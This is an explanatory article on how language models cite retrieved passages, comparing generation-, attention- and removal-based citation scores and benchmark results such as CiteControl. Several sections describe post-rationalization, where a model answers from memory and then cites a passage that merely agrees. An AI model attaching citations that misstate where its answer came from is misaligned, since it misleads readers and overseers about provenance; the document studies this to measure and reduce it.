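# Attributing language-model answers to source documents: citation scores from generation, attention and retrieval compared

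## What a citation for a model's answer can mean

A citation in a language model's answer is a marker, usually a number in square brackets, that links a statement to a source text. Commercial chatbots cite often. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports citation rates between 86% and roughly 94% across six of them, depending on the region whose news the questions concerned. The chatbots that cited more were not clearly more accurate, though six systems are too few to settle that. A citation can mean that the source supports the statement or that the model took the statement from the source. These are different, because a source can support a statement that the model did not take from it.

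### Retrieval, tokens and attention

A language model is a program that continues text. Training on a large body of writing stores facts in its parameters, the numbers that make up the model. Researchers call this store parametric memory. It goes out of date and comes without references, so retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a search step before the model answers. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) describes two parts of such a system: a retriever, which finds relevant documents, and a generator, typically a language model, which writes an answer based on them. Each retrieved text included in the model's prompt is called a passage, and the citations point to these passages.

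*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a review of 134 papers, notes that standard RAG has no built-in way of referring back to its sources, so builders have to add one. They usually choose in-line markers, which appear in 62% of the papers.

The model reads and writes in tokens, pieces of text that may be a word, part of a word, a digit or a bracket. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a decoding rule picks one, and the step repeats with that token added to the text. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

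$$p(r \mid q, S) = \prod_i p(t_i \mid q, S, t_{<i})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $S$ the set of passages, $t_i$ the $i$-th token of the response $r$, and $t_{<i}$ all the response tokens before it. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 ≈ 0.68. A marker such as [4] also consists of tokens, so the model assigns it a probability and generates it like any other word, without checking where the preceding sentence came from.

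Attention heads are the parts of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, that move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the ones before it. The weights are never negative and add up to one, and they set how much the head draws from each position. One head may put almost all its weight on the previous token, while another puts it on an earlier mention of the same name. Llama-3.1-8B, the open Meta model that van Dort and Heuss studied, has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of 32 layers. When the model writes an answer, each head's weights record how much each answer token drew on each token of each passage.

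### A question that needs two passages

*Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) gives a small example in which the question is when a coup took place in the capital of the DR Congo, and the prompt contains four passages. Passage [2] gives Kinshasa as the capital, and passage [4] reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. Passages [1] and [3] are distractors, which the answer does not need. The correct output is "28 March 2004", with citations to [2] and [4].

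Stated generally, the input is a question $q$ and a set of passages $S = \{s_1, \ldots, s_n\}$, and the output is a response $r$ together with a subset $E$ of the passages as evidence. A citation method gives each passage a number $M(r, s)$, its citation score, and a separate rule turns the numbers into citations, for instance by taking the two highest. There are three families of scores:

- Generation-based citation scores a passage by the probability of the marker that the model writes for it, and gives zero to a passage without a marker.
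- Attention-based citation adds up the attention that the answer's tokens pay to the passage's tokens, and combines the sums from the different heads.
- Retrieval-based citation leaves the model out and uses a search method to rank the passages against the answer, or against question and answer together.

Of the two passages needed to answer the coup question, passage [4] is explicit evidence because it contains the answer word for word. Passage [2] is implicit evidence because a reader needs it to connect the question's "capital" to Kinshasa, although it contains no date. Questions of this kind involve a chain of facts, and each step in the chain is called a hop. The passage that states the final answer, here [4], is hop 0. The passage one step earlier, [2], is hop −1, and longer chains continue to −2 and −3.

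An implicit passage can have very few words in common with the answer. Buchmann and Gurevych measured this on MuSiQue, a dataset of two- to four-hop questions over Wikipedia paragraphs. They computed the share of the answer's words that appears in each kind of passage and found 97% at hop 0, 12% one hop earlier, and 10% in the distractors. Shared words alone therefore barely distinguish the passage about the capital from an irrelevant one. Any score that relies on the answer's wording will have trouble identifying implicit passages.

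Evidence can be implicit even when the facts don't form a chain. A passage that settles a yes-or-no question rarely contains "yes" or "no" as an answer. If a question asks how much time passed between two events, one article may date the first event and another the second, and the answer, "28 days", may appear in neither. Buchmann and Gurevych call this last type "intersection" because the answer comes from combining facts that don't depend on each other. They distinguish it from the multi-hop type, where one fact leads to the next and the last fact is the answer.

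The model can fail on the coup question in two ways. If it answers "1960", no combination of the four passages supports the answer, so no choice of citations could fix it. Buchmann and Gurevych call this response failure. If the model gives the right date but cites [3] and [4], the answer is valid and the prompt contains the evidence for it, but the citations give the reader only half of that evidence. This is citation failure, and the reader must then search for the missing piece or discard a correct answer.

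Validity in this sense depends on the passages, so a true answer can still be invalid. Kinshasa has seen more than one coup attempt, including one on 19 May 2024. If a model produced that date from memory and none of the four passages reported it, the result would be a response failure. A better citation method can help with citation failures but not response failures, so a test that combines the two will count mistakes in the answers as citation errors.

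### Support and use

The word "attribution" has had two meanings in this field. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) traced them to two research communities that had used the word for unrelated techniques. One looked for sources that confirm an output (corroborative attribution, or support), and the other looked for the data that made a model produce it (contributive attribution, or use).

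Support has the older definition in the literature on generated text. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) formalized it, first for standalone propositions and then for utterances that depend on context. In everyday words, a source supports a statement if one can truthfully put "according to this source" in front of it. The extension to context matters because "28 March 2004", for example, is not a proposition, and one can test it only after expanding it into something like "a coup took place in the capital of the DR Congo on 28 March 2004". Worledge and colleagues list three standards of varying strictness for such a test: the source contains the statement verbatim, the source contains a paraphrase with the same truth conditions, or the statement follows logically from the source.

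None of these standards depends on the model, so the same passages would support the same response from a different model. Use, by contrast, is a relation between a source, a statement and one particular model. In the formal definition by Worledge and colleagues, support is a function of the statement and the source, while the function for use is also indexed by the model. Use also requires a counterfactual, a comparison with what would have happened without the source.

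Their own counterfactual compares the model with one trained without the source. In their example, a model asked for the moon's diameter answers "3,475 kilometers". A training text counts as contributing if a model trained without it would have answered "at least 3,000 kilometers", because the original claim does not follow from that, but not if it would have answered "3,475,000 meters", which is the same claim in other units. For RAG, the counterfactual is what the model would have done without the passage in its prompt, and Buchmann and Gurevych describe the usual measurement as the change in the output's probability.

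Whether the answer is correct is a third question, and some evaluations measure all three separately. *ProvenAI* (2026) checks whether the answer matches a reference answer, whether the cited titles match those of the documents that a dataset lists as supporting, and whether removing a passage changes the answer or the pattern of citations. A system can do well on any one of these checks and badly on the others.

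Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, combine support and use in one definition. A citation that links a statement to a passage is faithful if it meets three conditions:

1. The passage is among those that the system retrieved and placed in the model's context.
2. The passage supports the statement.
3. The passage had a causal impact on the statement.

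Most evaluations stop at the second condition, which Wallat and colleagues call citation correctness. (Elsewhere in the RAG literature "faithfulness" often means just this, that the answer agrees with its sources, so the word needs checking wherever it turns up.)

Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model asked "What is the capital of Germany?" with two documents in the prompt. Document 1 names Berlin as the capital, and document 2 praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model takes the answer from document 1 and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model produces "Berlin" from its training and then cites document 1 because it agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful. If it produces "Berlin" from its training and cites document 2 because the word appears there, the citation is both unfaithful and wrong. Wallat and colleagues call the last two cases post-rationalization, meaning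 that the model cites a passage that seems to fit but did not produce the answer. The output is identical in the first two cases, including the citation marker, so a reader can't determine from the output alone whether the citation is faithful.

They also allow for a citation to a passage that influenced the answer but does not contain the statement. The coup question makes this case awkward. Passage [2] may well have helped the model reach the date, and a complete answer cites it, but [2] alone does not support "28 March 2004". Applying the second condition strictly to one passage at a time would rule out half of the correct evidence. When an answer depends on a chain of facts, support has to be judged for the cited passages as a set. A reader who does not know that Kinshasa is the capital can confirm the response from [2] and [4] together, but not from either alone. Buchmann and Gurevych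 avoid this problem by defining their task over sets of evidence.

### What citations are for

Buchmann and Gurevych require only that the cited passages support the response, so that a reader can verify it. In their view, a model should therefore cite the relevant passages even when its parametric memory already contains the facts. For example, a model trained on a hundred accounts of the 2004 coup would still have to cite [2] and [4].

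Wallat and colleagues think a citation is also a claim about how the answer arose. They start from the dictionary sense of "attribute", which is to explain something by indicating a cause. If the model answered from memory, they want it to cite itself or leave the citation out. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) share this reading in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* and call the citation marker "a promise about provenance". Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) share it too, and in *Cited but Unused* they treat every citation as two claims, one about support and one about origin.

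The verification and origin standards conflict in a common situation, when the model answers with the date it learned in training and passage [4] in the prompt gives the same date. Under the verification standard, the answer should cite [4], but under the origin standard that citation is post-rationalization, so a single kind of marker cannot satisfy both.

The advantage of the verification standard is that readers can apply it without access to the model. A passage that gives a date supports that date, however the model arrived at it. The argument for the origin standard is strongest where readers cannot easily check for themselves. Wallat and colleagues point to law and medicine, where it takes expertise to judge whether a document supports an answer. There a reader is likely to take the citation as a sign that the system worked from the document. Van Dort and Heuss describe a system that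 recalls a drug interaction from training and attaches a document that happens to confirm it. Nothing is wrong with that answer, but problems arise if the document changes and the system still gives the answer it recalled. Origin also matters for fixing errors because, as Worledge and colleagues observe, a source that confirms or refutes an output does little to explain why the model produced it.

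Abbas and colleagues go further and hold that a passage cannot confirm a claim it did not produce, even if the two agree. That seems too strong. A reliable article that dates the coup to 28 March 2004 confirms the answer, and arguably confirms it better if the model reached it independently. They argue more convincingly that if a model produces an answer first and then picks a citation to match, agreement is guaranteed, and the model may not mention a passage that disagrees. Across six open models, they found that between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could test came from the model's memory while the relevant passages were in the prompt.

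A model that has memorized a fact may still answer from the passages it is given. In the same experiments, the researchers replaced a fact in the passages with a false one and asked again. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, could produce 220 of the original facts without any passages, but it followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases. A builder therefore cannot tell whether a model used a passage by checking whether it had memorized the fact. Someone checking a single date does not need to know whether the model used the passage, but a hospital does if its answers must change whenever it revises its drug guidance. Testing whether a passage supports an answer does not show whether the model used it.

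## How to test whether a citation is right

An evaluator can check whether the cited passages support an answer by comparing them with a list of the passages the answer requires, or by having a judge read them. To check whether the model used particular passages, the evaluator can remove them from its input and measure how much less probable the same answer becomes.

### Recall and precision against known evidence

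Some datasets list the passages that each question requires. Researchers call this list gold evidence. If $E^*$ is the list and $E$ the set of passages that the model cited, two fractions compare them:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|E \cap E^*|}{|E^*|} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|E \cap E^*|}{|E|}$$

The coup question requires passages [2] and [4]. If a model cites [3] and [4], it cites one of the two required passages, and one of its two citations is right, so recall and precision are both 1/2. Citing all four passages gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/2, and citing only [4] gives a recall of 1/2 and a precision of 1. Low recall is usually worse for a reader who wants to verify the answer, because they have to search for the missing passage, while an unnecessary citation only gives them more to read.

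Both fractions are accurate only if the annotators list every passage that supports the answer. If passage [5] repeats the report in [4] but the annotators listed only [4], a citation to [5] counts as an error, even though [5] supports the answer just as well.

Buchmann and Gurevych built the CiteControl benchmark from datasets that specify all the evidence for each answer. Each question comes with about 20 passages and an answer that a program can check.

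| Dataset | Test questions | Answer | Required passages (average) | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepliQA | 2,087 | A phrase copied from the evidence | 1.0 | Mostly paragraphs of the same document |
| BoolQ-M | 2,173 | Yes or no | 1.0 | Random paragraphs from other questions |
| MuSiQue | 2,417 | The end of a chain of two to four facts | 2.4 | Wikipedia paragraphs |
| NeoQA | 1,157 | One of six options, from a two-fact chain or the time between two events | 1.9 | Articles from the same invented news timeline |

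The distractors are much harder to rule out in some of these datasets than in others. In BoolQ-M, the evidence contains 72% of the question's words on average, and the distractors only 27%. In MuSiQue, the required passages contain 36% to 46%, depending on the hop, and the distractors 43%. A near-perfect score on BoolQ-M is therefore weak evidence of how well a method chooses between passages on the same subject.

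BoolQ-M is a version of the older dataset BoolQ in which a language model replaced the real names with fictional ones. This mostly prevented models from answering from memory. Without any passages, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 83.3% of the BoolQ questions correctly but 45.2% of the BoolQ-M questions, slightly worse than guessing. MuSiQue kept its real names, and the same model had an answer score of 36.0 without passages and 75.8 with them. The model may therefore have answered some MuSiQue questions correctly without using the passages, and gold evidence can't show which ones.

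### Filtered recall

A wrong answer has no correct citations, so Buchmann and Gurevych leave it out of the count. Their main measure, filtered recall, is the average recall over $Q^f$, the questions that the model answered correctly:

$$R_k^f = \frac{1}{|Q^f|} \sum_{q \in Q^f} \frac{|E_k(q) \cap E^*(q)|}{|E^*(q)|}, \qquad k = |E^*(q)| + 1$$

$E_k(q)$ contains only the first $k$ citations, so a model can't raise its score by citing everything. An answer to a BoolQ-M or NeoQA question counts as correct if it matches the reference exactly. For RepliQA and MuSiQue, an answer counts as correct if its word overlap with the reference scores above 0.7 out of 1.

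For the coup question, $k$ is 3. A model that writes [3], [4], [2] gets full marks because both required passages are among the first three citations. A model that writes [1], [3], [4], [2] gets half because only one of them is. The extra place allows one wrong citation without penalty, so a model can reach a filtered recall of 100% even if every answer has a superfluous citation.

Counting only the questions a model answered correctly changes the results considerably. On MuSiQue, it raises the recall of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B from 62.5% to 76.1%. Buchmann and Gurevych give about 14 points as the largest difference on this dataset, but their own results include a larger one, from 44.0% to 63.2% for the smaller Qwen3-4B.

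A drawback of the filter is that it gives each model a different set of questions. A stronger model answers more of the hard questions correctly, so its citations are tested on harder questions than a weaker model's. The set can also be very small. Qwen3-0.6B answered 1.1% of the MuSiQue questions correctly, so its filtered recall of 50.0% is based on about 27 questions. Comparing citation methods on the same answers from one model avoids both problems.

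### Automatic judges of support

Most deployed systems have no gold evidence, so evaluators use automatic judges such as entailment models, which are classifiers that estimate whether a statement follows from a source text. Two common ones are TRUE, built on Google's T5-XXL model, and MiniCheck, which has only 770 million parameters. *MiniCheck* (2024) used GPT-4 to write training examples with realistic factual errors, and the resulting model matched GPT-4's accuracy on the paper's benchmark at 1/400 of the cost.

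These judges make many mistakes. Buchmann and Gurevych use MiniCheck for questions about scientific articles and TRUE for summaries of government reports, because the evidence lists for both are incomplete. They put the judges' accuracy on these two tasks at over 75%, but note that accuracy can drop to about 50% in complex cases, which is why they wanted gold evidence for questions that combine several passages. If a judge is wrong on up to a quarter of its verdicts, a lead of two or three points for one citation method may come from the judge's errors.

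In experiments with altered passages by Abbas and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B still gave the original number in 35 cases, although the cited passage never contained it. An entailment model should have scored these citations low, but it gave them an average of 0.329, higher than the 0.214 for answers that followed the altered passages. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's habit of citing a passage that agrees with what it has written. But no passage agreed on the number, so it is more likely that the entailment model fails to detect a changed number when the surrounding words match.

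A general-purpose language model can also act as the judge. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) tested three of them and found that they agreed with one human annotator on 90% to 95% of claims and with another on 80% to 90%. The two annotators agreed with each other on 87.8% of the 49 claims that both labeled, so some of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as support. Agreement was lower for longer reports in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), where researchers agreed with a model judge on 75% of citations and on 69% of verdicts about whether a claim had full support. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge had accepted a claim that the researchers did not consider fully supported. Leaving out one system whose claims were hard to interpret raised agreement to 81% on citations and 75% on verdicts.

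Adding more judges may not help, because errors that lean in one direction don't cancel out. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) makes this argument against juries of models, since averaging several arbitrary thresholds still leaves the result without a reference point. It recommends instead calibrating the judge on a sample with gold labels and bounding the error that remains. A builder would therefore need to label some of the system's own citations by hand, since a judge's accuracy on news questions may not carry over to drug guidance.

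When a system shortens passages before the model sees them, the judge should still read the original text, because that is what a reader who follows the citation will find. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, scored citations from a system that replaces passages with summaries. Citation precision was 0.86 when the judge read the summaries and 0.12 when it read the matching parts of the original texts. The second figure is probably too low, because the same entailment model both located those parts and scored them, and it had not been calibrated against human labels.

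### Removal tests

Unlike these checks, a removal test uses the model that wrote the answer. It takes one or more passages out of the prompt, then runs the model on the shortened prompt followed by the original answer. This recomputes the probability of each answer token without generating new text.

The simplest version, leave-one-out, removes each passage in turn and records the fall in log-probability:

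$$\text{LOO}(s) = \log p(r \mid q, S) - \log p(r \mid q, S \setminus \{s\})$$

If removing a passage halves the answer's probability, the passage scores $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, whether the probability fell from 0.90 to 0.45 or from 0.02 to 0.01. With 20 passages, the test takes 21 runs, one with every passage present and 20 that each leave out a different passage.

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) cuts this computation by a factor of more than 300. It reuses stored computations for the text before the removed passage, tests groups of passages before single ones, and uses a small model in place of the large one. Using a small model is the riskiest of these shortcuts, because whether a passage is used depends on the model, and a small model stores less knowledge. Still, on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require several Wikipedia articles, the scores from an 8-billion-parameter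 Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter one.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove many passages at once. They describe each removal by a vector $v$ with a 1 for every passage that stays and a 0 for every passage that goes, and write $f(v)$ for the probability of the original answer under that removal. Their method has three steps:

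1. Draw $n$ random vectors, in which each passage stays with probability 1/2.
2. Compute $f(v)$ for each and convert it to $g(v) = \log \frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)}$. A probability has to lie between 0 and 1, but $g$ can take any value, which suits a linear model better.
3. Fit a linear model to the results and use its weights as the passages' scores:

$$\min_{w,\, b}\; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(g(v_i) - w \cdot v_i - b\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

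The last term is a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero. This is appropriate because a statement usually depends on only a few sources, and it keeps the number of removals small. In one example with 98 source sentences, 32 removals were enough. The method still takes about 32 times as much compute as generating the answer, but the runs can be done in parallel and reused for every statement in the answer.

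All these tests need the probability of a fixed text. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that models available only through a company's interface usually don't provide this probability.

### Scoring the scores

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared methods of scoring use by two measures. The top-$k$ drop removes the $k$ passages that a method ranks highest, $T_k$, and records how far the answer's log-probability falls:

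$$\text{drop}_k = \log p(r \mid q, S) - \log p(r \mid q, S \setminus T_k)$$

A larger drop means that the method picked passages on which the answer depended more. The second measure, the linear datamodeling score, takes all the scores into account. Park and colleagues devised it in 2023 to evaluate methods that trace a model's predictions to its training data. An evaluator draws $m$ random removals, adds up the scores $\tau$ of the passages that stay in each, and checks whether these sums put the removals in the same order as the actual probabilities:

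$$\text{LDS} = \rho\big(\{f(v_1), \ldots, f(v_m)\},\; \{\tau \cdot v_1, \ldots, \tau \cdot v_m\}\big)$$

Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders agree completely and around 0 if they are unrelated.

Each measure favors one method. No method can beat leave-one-out on the top-1 drop, because leave-one-out computes that drop for every passage. The linear datamodeling score favors ContextCite, which fits a linear model to random removals, because it rewards scores that linearly predict the effects of such removals. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, found this expected advantage, with ContextCite scoring between 0.77 and 0.97 across three models and three datasets. The order of the methods changed when they ranked them by whether the selected text let the model answer correctly and whether the ranking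 held up after further training. A high score on either measure shows that a method predicts the effects of removals well, but there are two common situations in which removals don't reveal which passages the model used.

### When two passages say the same thing

Suppose the prompt for the coup question contains a fifth passage that repeats [4]. The answer "28 March 2004" has these probabilities:

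| Passages removed | Probability of the answer | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0 |
| [4] | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| [5] | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| [4] and [5] | 0.20 | 1.50 |

When two passages support the same answer, leave-one-out gives both a score near zero, because the model can still use one when the other is removed. A builder who cites only high-scoring passages would cite neither, although the answer depends heavily on having one of them.

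Random removals do better here, because a quarter of them remove both passages. Fitting the linear model to the four cases above, without the penalty, gives [4] a weight of 1.84 and [5] a weight of 1.74. But the fit is poor: it predicts a probability of 0.36 with neither passage and about 0.77 with either one alone, where the true values are 0.20 and nearly 0.90. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this failure when many sources contain the same information, and suggest setting a few removals aside to check the predictions. The problem gets worse with more copies. With five, only one random removal in 32 removes them all, so 32 removals have a 36% chance of never showing the drop.

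Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide credit more evenly between duplicate passages. They average a passage's effect over every possible order of adding the passages. In the example, adding [4] first raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.89, and adding it after [5] raises it from 0.88 to 0.90. The average increase is 0.355, and the same calculation gives 0.345 for [5]. An exact calculation for 20 passages would need over a million combinations, so *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) describes it as feasible only for small numbers of documents. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which compares Shapley values with leave-one-out for choosing which passages to keep, recommends leave-one-out only when computation is limited. *MaxShapley* (2025) greatly reduces the computation by dividing up support scores instead of answer probabilities,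 so its credit no longer measures how much the model used each passage.

Equal credit also doesn't show that the passages are duplicates. Two passages that each contribute half of an answer can receive the same values as two copies that each contribute all of it, as *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) shows for interchangeable models. It helps to test passages by keeping only them as well as by removing them. Trinh and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model recovers with only the top-ranked text and how much it loses when that text is removed. For Qwen3-32B, ContextCite's top-ranked segment recovered 57% of the accuracy gained from the full context, but removing it lost only 7%. A segment that is sufficient but not necessary has a substitute, either elsewhere in the prompt or in the model's memory.

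### When the model already knows the answer

Now suppose the model learned the date of the coup in training. The answer might have a probability of 0.90 with all passages, 0.89 without [4] and 0.88 without any passages. Leave-one-out gives [4] a score of 0.01, the same as [5] received in the duplicate example. Here every passage looks unused whichever combination is removed, because removing text from the prompt doesn't change the model's parameters.

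Trinh and colleagues created this situation deliberately. They trained three models further on a collection of cybersecurity texts, then asked them questions with six context segments, three from that collection and three from other texts. After this training, the scores of the three methods that rely on the answer's probability shifted downward. The rankings also changed. Across four methods, agreement between the rankings before and after training was between 0.34 and 0.56, where 1 means identical order. When they used the scores to predict which segments came from the training texts, the best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

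Whether a low score is a mistake in such a case depends on what "use" means. Trinh and colleagues want a passage with relevant knowledge to score high even if the model already has that knowledge. Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider a low score unintuitive but correct if the model did not rely on the passage. Their reading is closer to the causal definition, but it assumes that a model that could have answered from memory did so, which is often false. Even when Qwen2.5-7B knew the original fact, it followed the altered passages described above in 87% of cases. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a classifier reading the model's internal state attributed 87.1% of answers to the context when either memory or context would have been sufficient. Of these two results, only the one from the altered passages is causal evidence. A removal test shows whether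 the model needed the passage, but a model can take its answer from a passage it did not need.

Abbas and colleagues tested how well removal scores separate answers that came from memory, as identified with the altered passages, from the rest. They report the probability that a test correctly orders a random pair of answers, one of each kind, so guessing scores 0.5. Leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models, and removing all passages at once scored between 0.62 and 0.75. ContextCite, which they ran on one model, scored 0.51. Removing everything is worth the one extra run because it can separate duplicates from memory in clear cases like the two examples here, but it is not reliable enough to label individual citations.

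### Deleting a passage or hiding it

A passage can be removed from the model's view by deleting its text, as ContextCite does, or by masking it, which leaves the text in place but blocks attention to its tokens in every layer and head. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), whose method AT2 learns from removals, uses masking.

Deleting a passage can affect the rest of the context. Later text moves forward, and if the passages are renumbered, [5] becomes [4]. Deletion can also change what a pronoun refers to. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "He" refers to John, so the test changes one fact as well as removing another. Masking keeps the positions and numbers the same, but it doesn't fix the pronoun because Charlie's name is still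 hidden from the model.

Masking a passage also requires blocking attention to it from all later tokens, including those in other passages. The internal state a model computes for a token depends on the text before it, which is why Liu and colleagues can reuse stored computations only up to the removed passage. When the model processes "Kinshasa" in passage [4], it may already have drawn on passage [2], which names the city as the capital. If a builder blocks only the answer's attention to [2], that information can still reach the answer through [4], and [2] will look unused.

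Neither technique changes what the model has already written. In another example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, an answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Removing the passage with the birth year lowers the probability of the first sentence but hardly affects that of the second, because the first sentence still gives the year. Testing the second sentence alone would therefore reveal no source for it. A builder who scores answers sentence by sentence has to trace such a sentence to its source through the earlier one.

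## Scoring passages by the citations the model writes

Generation-based citation needs no extra runs of the model, unlike removal tests. When a model writes "28 March 2004 [4] [2]", it has already computed a probability for each token of both citation markers, so the system only has to save these probabilities and combine them into passage scores.

### From a marker to a score

The procedure has four steps:

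1. Put a number in square brackets in front of each passage in the prompt.
2. Add the question, an instruction to cite the passages that a reader needs to verify the answer, and a few examples of cited answers.
3. Let the model generate the answer and its markers.
4. Read off the probability of each marker's tokens and combine them into one score.

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) used this format with 100-word passages, two examples and at most three citations per statement. Many later papers rely on its benchmark, ALCE, which combines ASQA (ambiguous factual questions), QAMPARI (questions whose answer is a list) and ELI5 (how and why questions from a Reddit forum). Buchmann and Gurevych give the model three examples. For MuSiQue, they also show it an answer that reads "1960 [5] [9]", which shows that one answer can need two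 citations.

They score a marker with tokens $c_1, \ldots, c_m$ by the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$M^{\text{Gen}}(r, s) = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{m} p(c_i \mid x, c_{<i})\Big)^{1/m}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and the answer up to the marker. The root corrects for length, because a plain product shrinks with every extra token. Without it, [12] would tend to score below [4] in any tokenizer that splits 12 into two tokens.

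Suppose the model writes [4] with probabilities of 0.9 for the opening bracket, 0.6 for the digit and 0.99 for the closing bracket. The product is 0.535, and its cube root, the score, is about 0.81. Only the digit's probability concerns the choice of passage. The opening bracket's probability reflects whether the model cites anything at this point, and the closing bracket is almost automatic once the digit is there. Including the brackets makes an uncertain choice look confident and shrinks the differences between choices. If the digit's probability were halved to 0.3, the score would still be 0.64. For measuring only the model's confidence in its choice of passage, the digit's probability alone is the better score.

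Suppose the model writes the citation marker "4" with a probability of 0.6, and "2" had a probability of 0.35. If the answer never cites passage 2, the score discards that 0.35, because a passage without a marker gets zero. When an answer cites two of 20 passages, the other 18 tie at zero, so the scores can't be used to choose a third passage.

Scores within one answer are not directly comparable either, because each marker's probability depends on the markers before it. After [4], the model is unlikely to write 4 again, so the probability of 2 might rise to 0.9. With 0.7 for the opening bracket and 0.99 for the closing one, [2] would then score 0.85, more than [4] did, although the model gave 4 the higher probability when both were available. On CiteControl, their benchmark with known evidence, Buchmann and Gurevych rank citations by the order in which the model wrote them and ignore the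 probabilities.

The score measures how confidently the model writes a citation marker at a given point, which may not match how well the passage supports the answer. Van Dort and Heuss found that whether Llama-3.1-8B opens a citation bracket depends heavily on whether the document and the question name the same entity.

*SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more probable citations are better by sampling ten candidate citation strings for each statement and keeping the most probable. On HotpotQA, recall rose from 60.8 to 62.7, but precision fell from 77.9 to 75.5, and F1, which combines the two, fell from 64.1 to 63.4. This counts against using the probability of a citation marker as a measure of citation quality. However, the test used the probability of the whole string, which favors short strings, so a score with a length correction might do somewhat better.

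### Eighteen models on CiteControl

Buchmann and Gurevych ran 18 models from five families on CiteControl. The table gives the filtered recall of eight of them, in percent.

| Model | RepliQA | BoolQ-M | MuSiQue | NeoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.4 | 44.6 | 14.1 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.1 | 98.6 | 46.0 | 48.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6 | 99.3 | 54.3 | 61.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.2 | 98.8 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
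| Qwen3-8B | 98.6 | 99.8 | 68.0 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 76.1 | 81.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.6 | 100 | 74.2 | 91.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 87.0 | 93.8 |

On RepliQA and BoolQ-M, where each question needs one passage, every model with at least 3 billion parameters scored above 95%. The BoolQ-M scores show that models can cite implicit evidence, at least when the distractors are easy to rule out.

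All models did worse when the answer needed several passages. Model size explains only part of the differences, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored below the 8-billion one on MuSiQue. The Qwen3 and GPT models write out their reasoning before they answer and the Llama models don't, so the table doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from that of model family. Models that answered more questions correctly also tended to cite better (correlation 0.745 across models and datasets).

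Average recall makes the citations look more complete than they are. GPT-5.2 answered about 1,660 MuSiQue questions correctly but failed to cite at least one required passage in 504 of those answers, or 30%. Llama-3.1-8B did so in 734 of about 880 correct answers, or 83%. The main cause was too few citations. GPT-5.2's incompletely cited answers were one citation short on average, and 89% of the citations in them were correct. Llama-3.1-8B's were 1.3 short, and 87% were correct. Wrong citations mattered more on NeoQA, where Qwen3-8B's incompletely cited answers had nearly the right number of citations, but only 58% of those citations were correct.

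Missing citations are a particular problem for this kind of score, because the passages the model fails to cite all score zero, and those are the ones a builder most needs to find.

Recall was highest at hop 0, the passage that contains the answer, and fell at earlier hops. On the coup question, a model is therefore more likely to leave out [2], which names the capital, than [4], which gives the date. On NeoQA, most models had better recall on questions about the time between two events, where neither article contains the answer, than on two-fact chains, where one article does. Buchmann and Gurevych suggest that a passage with the exact answer biases the model towards citing only that passage.

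In most models, precision fell from the first citation marker to the last, so a builder who has to drop citations can start with the last ones. The GPT models were an exception, with high precision throughout.

Buchmann and Gurevych thought that models might cite worse when they could answer without the passages, because they would rely less on the prompt. But on MuSiQue, recall was higher for those questions. On the other two datasets they checked, the effect differed between models, so good citations don't show that the model needed the passages.

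### Training models to write better markers

Prompting alone worked badly for small models on long documents. *LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) numbered every sentence in the input so that a citation could point to a single sentence or a short range. With one example in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B reached an average citation F1 of 19.7, compared with 65.6 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Open models often broke the required format or found no evidence for a statement.

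Zhang and colleagues then built training data automatically:

1. A language model writes a question and an answer from a long text.
2. A search with the answer's sentences retrieves chunks of 128 tokens, and the model adds citations to these chunks.
3. The model picks out the supporting sentences in each cited chunk.
4. A filter discards examples with too few citations.

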